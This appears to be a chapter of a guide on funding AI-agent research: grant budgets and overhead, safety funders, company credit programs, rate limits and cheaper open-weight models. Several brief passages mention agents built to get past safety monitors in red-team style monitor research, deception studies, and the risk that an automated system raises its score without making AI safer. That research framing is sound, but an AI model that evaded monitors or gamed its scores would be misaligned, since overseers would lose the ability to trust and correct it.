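A group can still use an agent for the engineering alone, since the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did this well. Suppose a project would take a postdoc 40 hours at $45 an hour, including 30 hours of writing code and running tests. If a $200 agent run can do that 30-hour part, takes the postdoc three hours to check and succeeds 60% of the time, the part costs about $560 on average, compared with $1,350 if the postdoc does it. The other ten hours, spent choosing the question and deciding what the results mean, cost $450 either way.

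## Research grants and what they leave for agents

Most research grants pay mainly for people. At a university, part of the money also goes to overhead, the charge for buildings and administration. In the worked example below, a five-year US government grant of about $640,000 leaves roughly $4,000 a year for tokens and GPUs. AI safety funders tend to attach fewer conditions, and the largest now encourages groups to ask for more compute.

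### Government grants

NSF funded 8,377 new awards in fiscal year 2025, or 19% of the proposals it evaluated, and the average award was $260,362, according to figures Monmouth University took from NSF's financial report. That average is probably per year, because NSF has a standard measure that divides an award's total by its length in years, and because 8,377 awards of $260,362 would total only $2.2 billion, about a quarter of the agency's budget.

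The minimum award from CAREER, NSF's program for early-career faculty, is $400,000 over five years, or $500,000 in biology, engineering and polar research, according to Stanford University's guide to the July 2026 round. These minimums include overhead (Arizona State University, *Faculty Early Career Development Program (CAREER)*). Two 2026 awards in AI Analytics' copy of NSF's records are larger, at $650,000 and $639,433.

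The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most of its standard research projects through the R01 grant. Applicants can use a simplified budget if they ask for no more than $250,000 a year, and overhead is added to that. The European Research Council's Starting Grant, for researchers a few years past their doctorate, is normally worth up to €1.5 million over five years. That includes overhead, set at 25% of most direct costs (the costs of the project itself), so a full grant leaves about €240,000 a year for the research.

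US grants have also become harder to win. The physics organisation AIP cites a report in *Nature* that NSF planned to issue 46% fewer grants in fiscal year 2026 than its 2021 to 2024 average. NIH has been paying more multi-year awards in full from a single year's budget, which leaves less for new ones. According to Grant Witness (2026), which tracks US research grants, NIH found that this cut the number of new awards by 15% in 2025.

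### From one award to an agent budget

The $639,433 CAREER award went to Rohit Kannan at Virginia Tech to use machine learning to improve optimisation algorithms. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to about $127,900 a year. The table shows how a lab might spend a grant of that size. The costs are assumptions, not Kannan's actual budget, and include the same $70,000 for a student as the earlier salary comparison.

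| Item | Per year |
|---|---|
| Award | $127,900 |
| Doctoral student's stipend and benefits | $48,000 |
| Student's tuition | $22,000 |
| Professor's summer salary and benefits | $12,000 |
| Travel and publication | $3,000 |
| One-fifth of a $10,000 workstation | $2,000 |
| Overhead, at 55% of stipend, salary and travel | $34,650 |
| Left over | $6,250 |
| **Tokens and GPU rental, after their own overhead** | **about $4,000** |

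The university charges overhead on tokens too, so the $6,250 buys only about $4,000 of them. That would pay for around 220 of the 300-turn runs that cost $18 each on Fable 5.2, if they needed no GPUs. The deception run in Anthropic's August study could have cost about $2,100, so $4,000 would not quite pay for two projects like it.

Even $4,000 may be too high an estimate. If all costs except the workstation rise 3% a year, those above the "left over" line will total about $645,000 over five years, which is more than the award. The professor could free another $12,000 a year for tokens by giving up the summer salary. The minimum award of $400,000 would provide only $80,000 a year, which is less than the $96,400 a year that the student alone costs with overhead.

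The same lab could spend more on agents if its funder paid less overhead. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds AI safety research and other fields, limits overhead to 10%. A Schmidt grant of the same size would leave about $30,000 a year for agents, if the university accepted the lower rate. In 2025, NIH and NSF each tried to cap overhead at 15%, but federal courts blocked both caps.

### Rules for spending a grant on models

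US federal rules let a university charge a cost directly to a grant if it is reasonable, necessary for the project and traceable to it. API bills can usually meet this test, especially if each project has its own account or key. A subscription that a student uses for three projects and for email is harder to justify, and the university may treat it like office software, which overhead is supposed to cover. Prepaid credits can also be a problem near the end of a grant, because the project has to use them before the grant expires.

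Universities generally charge overhead on API use and rented GPUs, but not on tuition or on equipment that meets a price threshold. The federal threshold is now $10,000, although some universities use a lower one. At a 55% overhead rate, $10,000 of tokens uses up $15,500 of a grant, while a $10,000 GPU server uses up only $10,000. This favours buying hardware even when renting would suit the project better. Some universities waive overhead on cloud computing, so groups may want to ask whether the waiver covers model APIs. If it does, the agent budget in the example above would rise from $4,000 to $6,250.

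Under NIH's simplified budget, by contrast, overhead comes on top of the $250,000, so a lab that moves $10,000 from supplies to tokens can spend all of it on tokens.

Grant rules usually allow labs to move money from salaries to tokens. NSF lets universities shift funds between most budget categories without asking, with exceptions such as money set aside for workshop participants. NIH is also flexible, but it may treat a shift of more than a quarter of the year's budget as a sign that the project has changed, which would need approval. Labs are limited more by their commitments to students, whom they can't stop paying halfway through a degree. Money for agents is therefore most likely to come from an empty position. A postdoc who leaves six months early, for example, frees about $45,000.

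A five-year budget must also allow for prices that change within months. Fable's token prices have fallen quickly, while renting H100s has become more expensive. A proposal that promises a specific number of tokens or names a particular model will soon be out of date. A single "computing services" line covering both tokens and GPUs lets the lab adjust, and the lab can run a new pilot each year to see how much work the money will buy. While token prices are falling, the lab has little reason to buy several years of credits in advance.

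NSF committed Kannan's whole award at the outset, but only $390,000 of the $650,000 award, with the rest to follow in later years. A lab whose grant is committed in stages should not plan a large series of runs around money that NSF has yet to release.

### What AI safety funders offer

The table lists the grant sizes that funders have advertised since 2025. Several of these calls have closed, but the amounts are a reasonable guide to what a group can request.

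| Funder and program | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | $50,000 to $5 million | closed April 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | first grants usually $200,000 to $2 million a year, for 1–2 years | closed January 2026 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5,000 to $200,000 | mid-2026 |
| Alignment Project (UK) | £50,000 to £1 million | 2025 awards |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | up to $5 million | closed May 2026 |
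| Schmidt Sciences, multi-agent safety | up to $1 million, for 1–2 years | closed August 2026 |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. The terms in its first two rows come from Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on technical safety and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on governance. In another call, on AI for forecasting and reasoning, the funder expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million.

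The Long-Term Future Fund supports individuals and new projects. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, puts its giving at about $3 million and warns of possible delays while the fund is in transition. Based on the digest's totals, Coefficient Giving's 226 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, and Schmidt Sciences' 27 averaged $370,000. The 234 grants on Manifund, an open funding platform that can make decisions within days, averaged about $26,000. A doctoral student who needs a few thousand dollars for a pilot may find Manifund more useful than a much larger funder.

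The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which can provide cloud computing and API credits as well as money. The project has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute has announced its first 60 grantees. Schmidt Sciences manages the multi-agent call. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes that call and gives the 10% overhead limit. *Funding*, a March 2026 directory of safety grants, lists the trustworthy AI program.

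### What a nonprofit has left

A nonprofit pays for its own rent, accounting and management instead of tuition and university overhead. Suppose one with 12 staff receives $2 million a year, the top of Coefficient Giving's usual range for a first governance grant. At $120,000 per person, staff cost $1.44 million. If other running costs add 20%, the total is about $1.73 million, which leaves roughly $270,000 for tokens and GPUs. The grant is about sixteen times as large as the one in the CAREER example, but it leaves more than sixty times as much.

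The amount left for agents depends heavily on pay. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates that $1 million funds roughly ten person-years of work, or $100,000 each, but that estimate includes people changing careers and independent researchers. Groups that compete with AI companies for staff pay far more. If the nonprofit above raised its cost per person from $120,000 to $150,000, it would spend $2.16 million a year and have nothing left for agents.

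A general support grant lets an organisation spend the money as it sees fit, so it can move funds from an unfilled post to tokens without asking the funder. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving sets a higher standard for general support than for a specific project, and expects the organisation to have a track record. Newer groups will more often have project grants, and should ask for a flexible budget line for computing before they sign.

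### What funders say about paying for AI labour

Funders were already willing to pay for model use in early 2025. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million through its technical safety call, and the research expenses it would cover included API access to leading models. It was also open to grants for API credits alone and expected to decide some of these faster than usual. But at the time, most people would have used the credits to test models rather than to have agents do the research.

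The sums have grown quickly since. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It expects the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion. It encourages grantees to consider how they could spend more, such as on larger compute budgets or higher salaries. A group that gets only a modest increase may have to choose between the two, as the nonprofit above shows.

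Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. It was announced in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $52 million depends on hiring targets and compute needs, and that the plans include "semiautomated alignment theory". In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises pay well above nonprofit and academic norms and rules out large training runs. This suggests that much of the money will go to staff, with AI labour supporting them.

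Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. It doesn't say how much of either grant is for compute.

The most detailed proposal for funding agents directly comes from a member of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* suggests releasing the money in three stages. In the first, a group gets $5 million for a year, with $2 million for salaries and overhead and $3 million for fine-tuning, API use and GPUs. It has to show that spending more on its automated system produces more safety, by a measure agreed with the funder in advance. If it succeeds, it gets $14 million, including $10 million for running the system. If it succeeds again, it gets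 $108 million, including $100 million for running the system.

Staff and other overheads would fall from 40% of the first grant to about 7% of the last. At the $22 per agent-hour from Anthropic's April study, $100 million buys about 4.5 million agent-hours. If the remaining $8 million all paid for researchers at $300,000 a year, they would have one working hour for every 85 hours of agent time, so the plan can work only where a program can check nearly all the results.

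One small team that sought money on Manifund for automated safety research planned to spend its target amount on six months of salaries and overhead, and probably anything above the target on compute.

### Money from Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 could eventually add far more grant money than any current program. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the charitable commitments tied to the company's shares at about $144 billion, based on the November 23 closing price. These commitments include a company fund that holds 5% of the shares, stock that employees have pledged, and Anthropic's matching gifts. The seven founders have also said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but those pledges are not legally binding.

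Little of this will reach research groups soon. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that the founders may have to wait until November. Anthropic has not said when its fund will start paying out. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on.

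The amount that will go to AI safety is also unknown, since donors may prefer global health, animal welfare or local charities. Still, 0.1% of $144 billion would be $144 million, not much less than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024. A group writing a budget for 2027 should leave this money out, but it could prepare a larger version of its plan in case the money arrives.

A shortage of people to vet projects may also limit grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from Coefficient Giving's AI team, argues that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people can vet projects for them. Donors can already have Coefficient Giving's staff do this by joining one of its funds, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions.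 Where will it go?* If vetting is the bottleneck, large compute budgets may appeal to funders partly because one decision can allocate a lot of money.

### Agents or salaries

The main argument for paying for agents is speed, since a group doesn't have to hire anyone first. It can also stop at once if the work goes badly. The Apollo proposal rests on the view that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, which would leave too little time to spend large sums through hiring alone. It also identifies work that suits agents, such as building monitors that catch misbehaving models. One set of agents can try to get past a monitor while another improves it, and the score shows whether the monitor is getting better.

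Agents also provide many more hours than a person for the same money. The $100,000 that pays for a person-year at the Long-Term Future Fund's rate would buy 25,000 agent-hours at $4 each, before GPU costs. But if the agents worked in 48-hour runs and each run took three hours to check, the checking would take about 1,560 hours, or more than three-quarters of a working year, and a group that had spent the salary on tokens would have nobody to do it.

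A more serious objection is that a system can improve its score without making AI safer. The Apollo proposal accepts that this may happen and argues that funders would then learn to stop that line of work. One commenter replied that $100 million is a significant part of the money available for reducing extreme risks from AI, so a good score would have to mean real progress on a significant part of the problem. The author answered that funders have enough money to pay for this as well as everything else. The commenter's point still matters because a misleading score would also lead funders to the wrong next grant. The author also finds current models poor at coming up with ideas and reasoning about concepts, and expects many grants for that kind of work to fail early.

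Spending on salaries also trains researchers, which spending on tokens does not. A student who spends five years on a CAREER grant may go on to run a lab or check agents' work. Most of the money spent on leading models also goes to the companies whose products safety researchers are supposed to examine. A group that pays for Claude with a donation of Anthropic shares depends on Anthropic for both its funding and its model. It could reduce that dependence by running its main tests on more than one company's models and keeping some funding from other donors.

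Some people argue that funders should save their money until AI labour improves. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* attributes to the philosopher Will MacAskill the view that later grants could buy AI systems able to replace human researchers. It replies that other donors' AI shares will have grown just as fast by then, so the savings will matter less, and that people may have lost much of their influence over events. Falling token prices are a reason to postpone work that isn't urgent. But a group needs time to learn which tasks its agents can do and how to check the results, and it can start learning on a small budget.

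For most groups, it makes sense to first fund the people who will check the work, then pay for a pilot, and then expand only the parts whose scores can be trusted. The first stage of the Apollo proposal roughly follows this order, which would work as well with $50,000 as with $5 million. A lab that can spare only $4,000 a year could start with one well-defined task and use the results to apply for more funding.

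## Free credits, discounted seats and rate limits

AI companies give researchers free or discounted use of their models. Anthropic, for example, offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, more than twelve times the $4,000 a year that the grant in the CAREER example leaves for agents. But such credits rarely pay for GPUs, and account limits determine how quickly a group can use them.

### What the companies offer

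Anthropic's largest awards come from AI for Science, which gives free credits to research projects. In May 2025 a project could get up to $20,000, according to UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025), and the program focused on biology. In August 2026 Anthropic raised the maximum to $50,000 and opened the program to other scientific fields. Any researcher can apply. The announcement doesn't say whether the new fields include AI safety, so a safety group should ask before writing a proposal.

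The External Researcher Access Program also gives researchers API credits for work on safety and alignment. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company has given selected safety and societal-impact researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it sold the model commercially.

Anthropic has opened 10,000 seats on a discounted subscription for everyday use. Its *Claude Team plan for scientists* lists standard seats as free instead of $20 a month, and premium seats, which allow five times as much use, at $15 instead of $100. The head of a lab applies and can then add up to 25 people. Twenty-five premium seats cost $4,500 a year instead of $30,000. If every lab took 25 seats, the first 10,000 would serve only 400 labs.

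The free seats probably don't include Anthropic's best public models, called Fable. On ordinary Team plans, people with standard seats pay separately for Fable, while those with premium seats can use up to half of their weekly limit on it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. If the scientists' plan works the same way, a lab that wants Fable would do better to pay the $15 for a premium seat. Biologists and chemists can't use Fable for much of their work on either kind of seat, because it blocks professional biology and drug development questions.

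Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), the discount lasts a year, and the plan then renews automatically at whatever price applies at that time. Each lab can have only one plan, and may lose it after 90 days without use. Anthropic can close the offer at any time, but labs already on it keep their price for the rest of their discounted year if they remain eligible.

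The Anthropic Fellows program supports people instead of projects. Fellows spend four months on AI safety research with a mentor from the company. For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $60,000 for computing over the four months. Fellows mostly use open-weight models and public APIs, so the computing money is more flexible than credits. One month of that money is almost four times what the CAREER lab could spend on agents in a year.

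OpenAI has a much larger subscription program and a much smaller credit program. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI promises 100,000 researchers free access, including to Codex, through 2027, starting with 10,000 in summer 2026. Each approved researcher can invite four colleagues, who count towards the total. Only selected institutions take part, generally accredited universities that do a lot of research, so most nonprofits can't join.

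Nonprofits that do research can apply to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which offers up to $1,000 in API credits for work on safety and the effects of AI on society. That would pay for about 30 of the 300-turn runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for a pilot. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says credits usually arrive four to six weeks after a review ends. A group that applies in January may not receive credits until late April or May. It can't extend an award or add to it, but it can apply for another.

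Google's closest equivalent is the Gemini Academic Program, which gives academics API credits and higher rate limits. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* doesn't give an amount, but it lists evaluations and benchmarks, including those for safety, among the program's main interests. A separate Google Cloud program can pay for GPUs. Faculty and postdocs can get one award of up to $5,000, and doctoral students can get up to $1,000 a year, according to the grant directory Granted AI. At $2.74 an hour, $5,000 would rent an H100 for about 1,800 hours, though large cloud companies often charge more. Applicants need a proposal and a cost estimate, and Google's *Application guidelines* lists a decision time of six to eight weeks.

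| Program | What it gives | Duration | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic AI for Science | up to $50,000 in credits per project | usually months | any researcher |
| Anthropic team plan for scientists | free or $15 seats, 1 to 25 per lab | 12 months | lab heads at universities and nonprofit research institutes |
| Anthropic Fellows | about $15,000 a month for computing, plus a stipend | 4 months | individuals able to work full-time in the US, UK or Canada |
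| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | free access for a researcher and four colleagues | program runs through 2027 | researchers at selected institutions |
| OpenAI Researcher Access | up to $1,000 in API credits | 12 months | academics and research nonprofits |
| Gemini Academic Program | API credits and higher limits | at Google's discretion | academics |
| Google Cloud research credits | up to $5,000 for cloud services, including GPUs | varies | academics |

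### What $50,000 in credits buys

Inference cost $4 per agent-hour in Anthropic's August study. At that rate, a $50,000 award buys up to 12,500 agent-hours, enough to run five agents day and night for about 15 weeks. The 300-turn run on Fable 5.2, a more expensive model, costs about $6 an hour, so the same award would pay for about 8,300 hours.

Few groups could use that much on projects that train models, because they also need GPUs. The deception run in the August study used up to $960 of inference and about $1,180 of GPU time. An award of $50,000 would cover the inference for 52 such runs, but the GPU time would cost another $61,000. If the CAREER lab had to rent its GPUs, its $4,000 a year would pay for three runs if credits covered the inference, and fewer than two if they didn't. Those three runs would use less than $3,000 of the credits.

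Credits are therefore most useful to groups that already have GPUs, or whose experiments only query a model. The 52 runs would need about 17,000 GPU-hours, which would fit within an Accelerate allocation from ACCESS if an H100 can replace an H200. A lab that wants to work at this scale should apply for credits and an allocation at about the same time, so that neither runs out while the lab waits for the other.

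At three hours of checking per 48-hour run, 12,500 agent-hours would also take up about $35,000 of a postdoc's time.

### Why companies give, and what it means to depend on them

Anthropic says it launched AI for Science because making discoveries faster and cheaper would help with urgent problems. It started the Fellows program because it had found that supporting newcomers to safety research sped up progress on its own priorities, and because it wanted a wider range of perspectives. OpenAI says the benefits of advanced AI should not be "concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". It also wants researchers to tell it where its models fall short.

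The companies have a commercial interest too. A lab that builds a year of work around Claude will find it harder to leave when the discount ends, and 25 premium seats would then cost it $2,500 a month. Anthropic also recruits from its Fellows program, and over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer.

A safety group's main difficulty is that the company it is studying can withdraw its access. Google can remove credits at its discretion. OpenAI applies its ordinary usage policies to researchers using its credits, even when they study how people might misuse its models. In the program's FAQ, OpenAI tells researchers to appeal if they think their work got their account banned. Even if the appeal succeeds, a team with a paper deadline could lose weeks.

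Credits can affect which questions researchers study. The companies decide which proposals to support, so a researcher who needs another award, or hopes for a job with the donor, has a reason to avoid projects that might embarrass it. This could happen without the donor interfering with any results, which makes it hard to detect. Credits also make some models cheaper to test than others. A group with $50,000 for Claude and $1,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra can test Claude thoroughly but may be able to afford only a small sample from GPT-6.2 Astra.

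A small group that turns down free credits gains little independence if it then can't afford the research. A reasonable compromise is to use donated credits for development and pay for the decisive tests from other funds. In the 300-turn example, fifty runs on Fable cost about $900, which a small grant could cover. The group should also keep its prompts, code and outputs outside the company's systems, so that it can continue elsewhere if it loses its account. Papers that used donated credits should name the donor and the amount.

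### Spending caps and rate limits

Rate limits restrict how quickly a group can spend its credits. OpenAI says it uses them to prevent abuse, share access fairly and keep its servers from overloading. Companies set limits by account tier, and an account moves up as it spends more or builds a longer history.

Anthropic's API has three standard tiers, called Start, Build and Scale, with monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. New accounts may begin on a lower Evaluation tier. When an account reaches its cap, the API stops working for it until the first day of the next month unless Anthropic raises the limit. Retrying doesn't help, so an agent that reaches the cap overnight could leave rented GPUs idle.

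If donated credits count towards the cap, a lab on the Start tier would need more than eight years to use a $50,000 award. Anthropic may raise the cap when it makes the award, but the lab should confirm this before scheduling work.

Anthropic's limits apply to the whole organisation, so one student's agents can use up the allowance for everyone on the account. An administrator can prevent this by setting a lower limit for each workspace, which is a separate section of the account. OpenAI also lets an organisation set a spending limit for each project.

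### How many agents can run at once

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI counts text re-read from the cache towards its tokens-per-minute limit, which greatly reduces the number of agents an account can run at once.

Suppose an account can send 2 million input tokens a minute, and each agent finishes the 300-turn run in three hours. Each agent reads 50.85 million tokens over 180 minutes, or about 282,500 a minute. Only 0.319 million of those are new, or about 1,770 a minute.

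**agents at once = tokens allowed per minute / tokens that count per agent per minute**

If cached reads count toward the input limit, the account can run seven agents. If only new tokens count, the input limit allows more than 1,100 agents, but the output limit allows only 600. Two million tokens a minute is the actual input limit for Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's lowest standard tier. That tier also allows 400,000 output tokens a minute, and each agent writes about 667.

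The figure of seven is based on each agent's average use over the run, so it holds only if the agents start at different times. An agent's history grows with each turn, and by the end the agent reads about 532,000 tokens a minute, nearly twice the average. Seven agents that started together would pass the limit about halfway through, and only three could finish at full speed. The others would have to wait and retry, which would lengthen the run and may let cached text expire.

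The table shows the same calculation for real tiers, assuming that agents start at different times and that caching works throughout. The OpenAI limits are for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Account | Limit that binds first, per minute | Agents at once | Monthly spending cap | Runs within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start, Fable 5.2 | 100,000 output tokens | 150 | $500 | 27 |
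| Anthropic Build, Fable 5.2 | 300,000 output tokens | 450 | $1,000 | 55 |
| Anthropic Scale, Fable 5.2 | 800,000 output tokens | 1,200 | $200,000 | about 11,000 |
| OpenAI Build | 1 million tokens | 3 | set for each account | varies |
| OpenAI Launch | 4 million tokens | 14 | set for each account | varies |
| OpenAI Grow | 40 million tokens | 141 | set for each account | varies |

On Anthropic's two lower tiers, Start and Build, users would reach the monthly spending cap long before the rate limits. The Start tier could handle 150 agents at once, but its cap covers only 27 runs a month. One agent running nonstop would cost about $4,300 a month, more than four times the Build cap. The Scale cap would cover about 46 such agents.

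Reasoning considerably lowers the number of agents that can run at once. If each agent wrote another 2,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, it would produce 4,000 output tokens a minute, and the Start tier could run only 25 agents and the Scale tier 200.

On OpenAI's lowest tier, a group could run only three agents, but it can raise its limit to 40 million tokens by buying $500 of credits, according to the software company Respan. Donated credits may not count as purchases, so a group with a $1,000 award might still have to spend some of its own money or ask for a higher limit. OpenAI also counts a request's maximum allowed output toward the limit if it is larger than the prompt, so a program that allows 128,000 tokens for every reply will use up the limit quickly even when its prompts are short.

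One large project suggests that the top tier is enough for about a hundred agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes how Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran about 100 copies of Codex on an open-source project for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens, an average of about 14 million a minute, which is well above the Launch limit but about a third of the Grow limit.

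Google limits how fast some accounts can spend money, as well as their token use. Its three paid tiers allow $10, $50 and $200 of spending in any ten minutes. The 300-turn run on Gemini 4 Argon or Carbon costs about $14, or 78 cents per ten minutes, so accounts in these tiers could run about 12, 64 and 257 agents at once. The lowest tier also has a billing cap of $250, enough for 17 runs. Moving to the second tier requires $100 in payments and three days, and moving to the third requires $1,000 and 30 days.

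### Starting and restarting many agents

An account can also hit a limit by increasing its use too quickly. OpenAI advises accounts that have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute would take more than two hours. Anthropic lets an account's use rise each minute by a fixed amount above its recent peak, and that peak is lowered after a quiet period.

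These rules matter for agents that share a cluster. Suppose ten agents wait for the same batch of experiments and resume in the same minute, each with a history of 169,000 tokens. If their caches have expired, they will send 1.69 million tokens that Anthropic counts as new, more than three times the Start tier's limit for Fable 5.2. Restarting one agent per minute would mostly avoid this.

Batch processing has separate limits, so a group can use it for large sets of test questions without slowing its agents. Anthropic lets accounts on its lowest standard tier queue 200,000 requests. On OpenAI's lowest tier, the queue for GPT-6 Astra holds 3 million input tokens, enough for a thousand questions of 3,000 tokens each.

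### Why a subscription can't replace the API

Heavy users pay much less per token on a subscription than through the API. Subscribers all pay the same fee, so light users cover some of the cost of heavy users. In a July 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said one customer on a $200 plan had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of Claude, which may be a hundred times what the customer paid.

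Anthropic introduced weekly caps the following month. It told VentureBeat that most people on its largest plan at the time could expect 24 to 40 hours a week of Opus 4, then its most capable model. At $4 an hour, that much agent time would cost about $415 to $690 a month, still two to three times the plan's price. People who ran several agents at once would reach the cap sooner.

Current plans have similar caps. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* shows that Team plans have a five-hour limit and a weekly one, and OpenAI's plans have the same two kinds of limit. An agent that starts at midnight could reach its five-hour limit well before anyone arrives in the morning. Anthropic sells extra usage at standard rates, even on the scientists' plan.

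Running agents continuously can cost far more than a subscription fee. Steinberger's 100 agents cost $1.3 million in fast mode and would have cost about $300,000 at ordinary speed. The lower figure works out to $3,000 per agent per month, or about $4.20 an hour if the agents never stopped. A lab paying $15 for a premium seat can't expect as much work from it as from one of these agents.

The rules also limit what a group can do with its seats. Anthropic says the advertised limits on its individual plans assume "ordinary, individual usage". It tells developers of products and services to use API keys, and forbids them to send other people's requests through an individual subscription. A researcher who leaves an agent running on their own seat during lunch is probably within the rules, but a lab that pooled 25 seats to run a shared fleet of agents would risk breaking them. Anthropic reserves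 the right to enforce the rules without notice.

Scripts that run an agent unattended can still use a subscription for now. Anthropic planned to change how it handles such use but paused the plan in June 2026, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. A group on a Team plan can also spend its monthly API credits on scripted runs, so that those runs don't count toward its seats' limits.

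Because the rules can change during a project, seats make sense for work that a person supervises, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading results. Five premium seats cost a lab $900 a year. Overnight runs and anything involving more than a few agents should have an API budget from the start. A lab that plans to run them on its seats could need to find thousands of dollars halfway through.

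## Using cheaper and open-weight models

A group that can't afford the strongest model throughout a project can use a smaller closed model, pay by the token for a hosted open-weight model, run an open-weight model on its own GPUs, or use a strong model to plan the work and cheaper ones for the routine steps. The cheapest models cost an eightieth as much per token as Fable 5.2. But they fail more often, and some use more tokens per task, so the saving per usable result is smaller and sometimes disappears.

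### Prices and results

The table lists early December 2026 prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column shows what the 300-turn run described earlier would cost with each model, assuming every model takes the same steps.

| Model | Downloadable weights | New input | Cached input | Output | 300-turn run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | no | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $18.10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | yes | $2 | $0.20 (assumed) | $10 | $12 |
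| Amazon Ergo | yes | $1 | $0.03 | $3 | $2.20 |
| Muse Ember | no | $0.10 | $0.004 | $0.50 | $0.61 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | yes | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.27 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its input and output prices are from Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026). Its cached input price in the table is an assumption based on the earlier K3, for which cached input cost a tenth as much as new input. Amazon released Ergo on December 1. DeepSeek's prices are for off-peak hours, and Yotta Labs (2026) reports that they double at peak times. Meta triples Muse Ember's prices for prompts above 200,000 tokens, according to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026), so the run costs more on Ember than on DeepSeek.

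In a long agent run, the price of cached input matters most. Kimi charges a quarter of Fable's price for new input and output, but the run still costs two-thirds as much as it does on Fable because cached input probably costs the same. The price of cached input can also differ between hosts of the same model. ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) compares nine companies that sell Ergo by the token. Io Net charges the same as Amazon for input and output, but $0.08 for cached input, which raises the cost of the run from $2.20 to $4.72.

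Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on a range of tests. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software tasks) | 78.7 | 85.3 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 72.6 | 60.1 | 13.1 | 20.5 |
| DeepSWE (public software tasks) | 75.2 | 71.3 | 77.9 | 74.2 |
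| Terminal-Bench Science | 70.2 | 61.2 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| FrontierML | 53.5 | 57.5 | 29.6 | 24.5 |

The open-weight models match the closed ones on DeepSWE, but they score about half as much as the closed ones, or less, on the science and machine-learning tests, which are closer to what a research agent does. Amazon's choice of tests also matters, because Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests but loses to Kimi on eight of the nine public ones.

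A group that now uses Fable could start by trying Claude Opus 5.5, which beat it on two of these five tests. Opus's prices for new input and output are half of Fable's, at $4 and $20.

*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) covers two models missing from Amazon's comparison, Muse Ember and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Ember scored 36 at $0.14 per task and DeepSeek scored 33 at $0.60. DeepSeek's off-peak token prices are at most 50% higher than Ember's, so most of the fourfold cost gap probably comes from DeepSeek using more tokens. Meta's larger Muse Wonder scored 44 but cost $6.95 per task.

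### Cost per completed task

Amazon reports that Ergo passed 65.4% of the AI SWE tasks at an average cost of $1.41 per task. Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. Amazon's cloud division says Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), so Opus would have cost about $14 per task.

Adding a postdoc's time at $45 an hour to the cost of each run, then dividing by the pass rate, gives the cost per accepted result:

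| Time to check each run | Ergo | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (automatic test) | $2.16 | $16.50 |
| 15 minutes | $19 | $30 |
| 1 hour | $71 | $69 |
| 3 hours | $209 | $175 |

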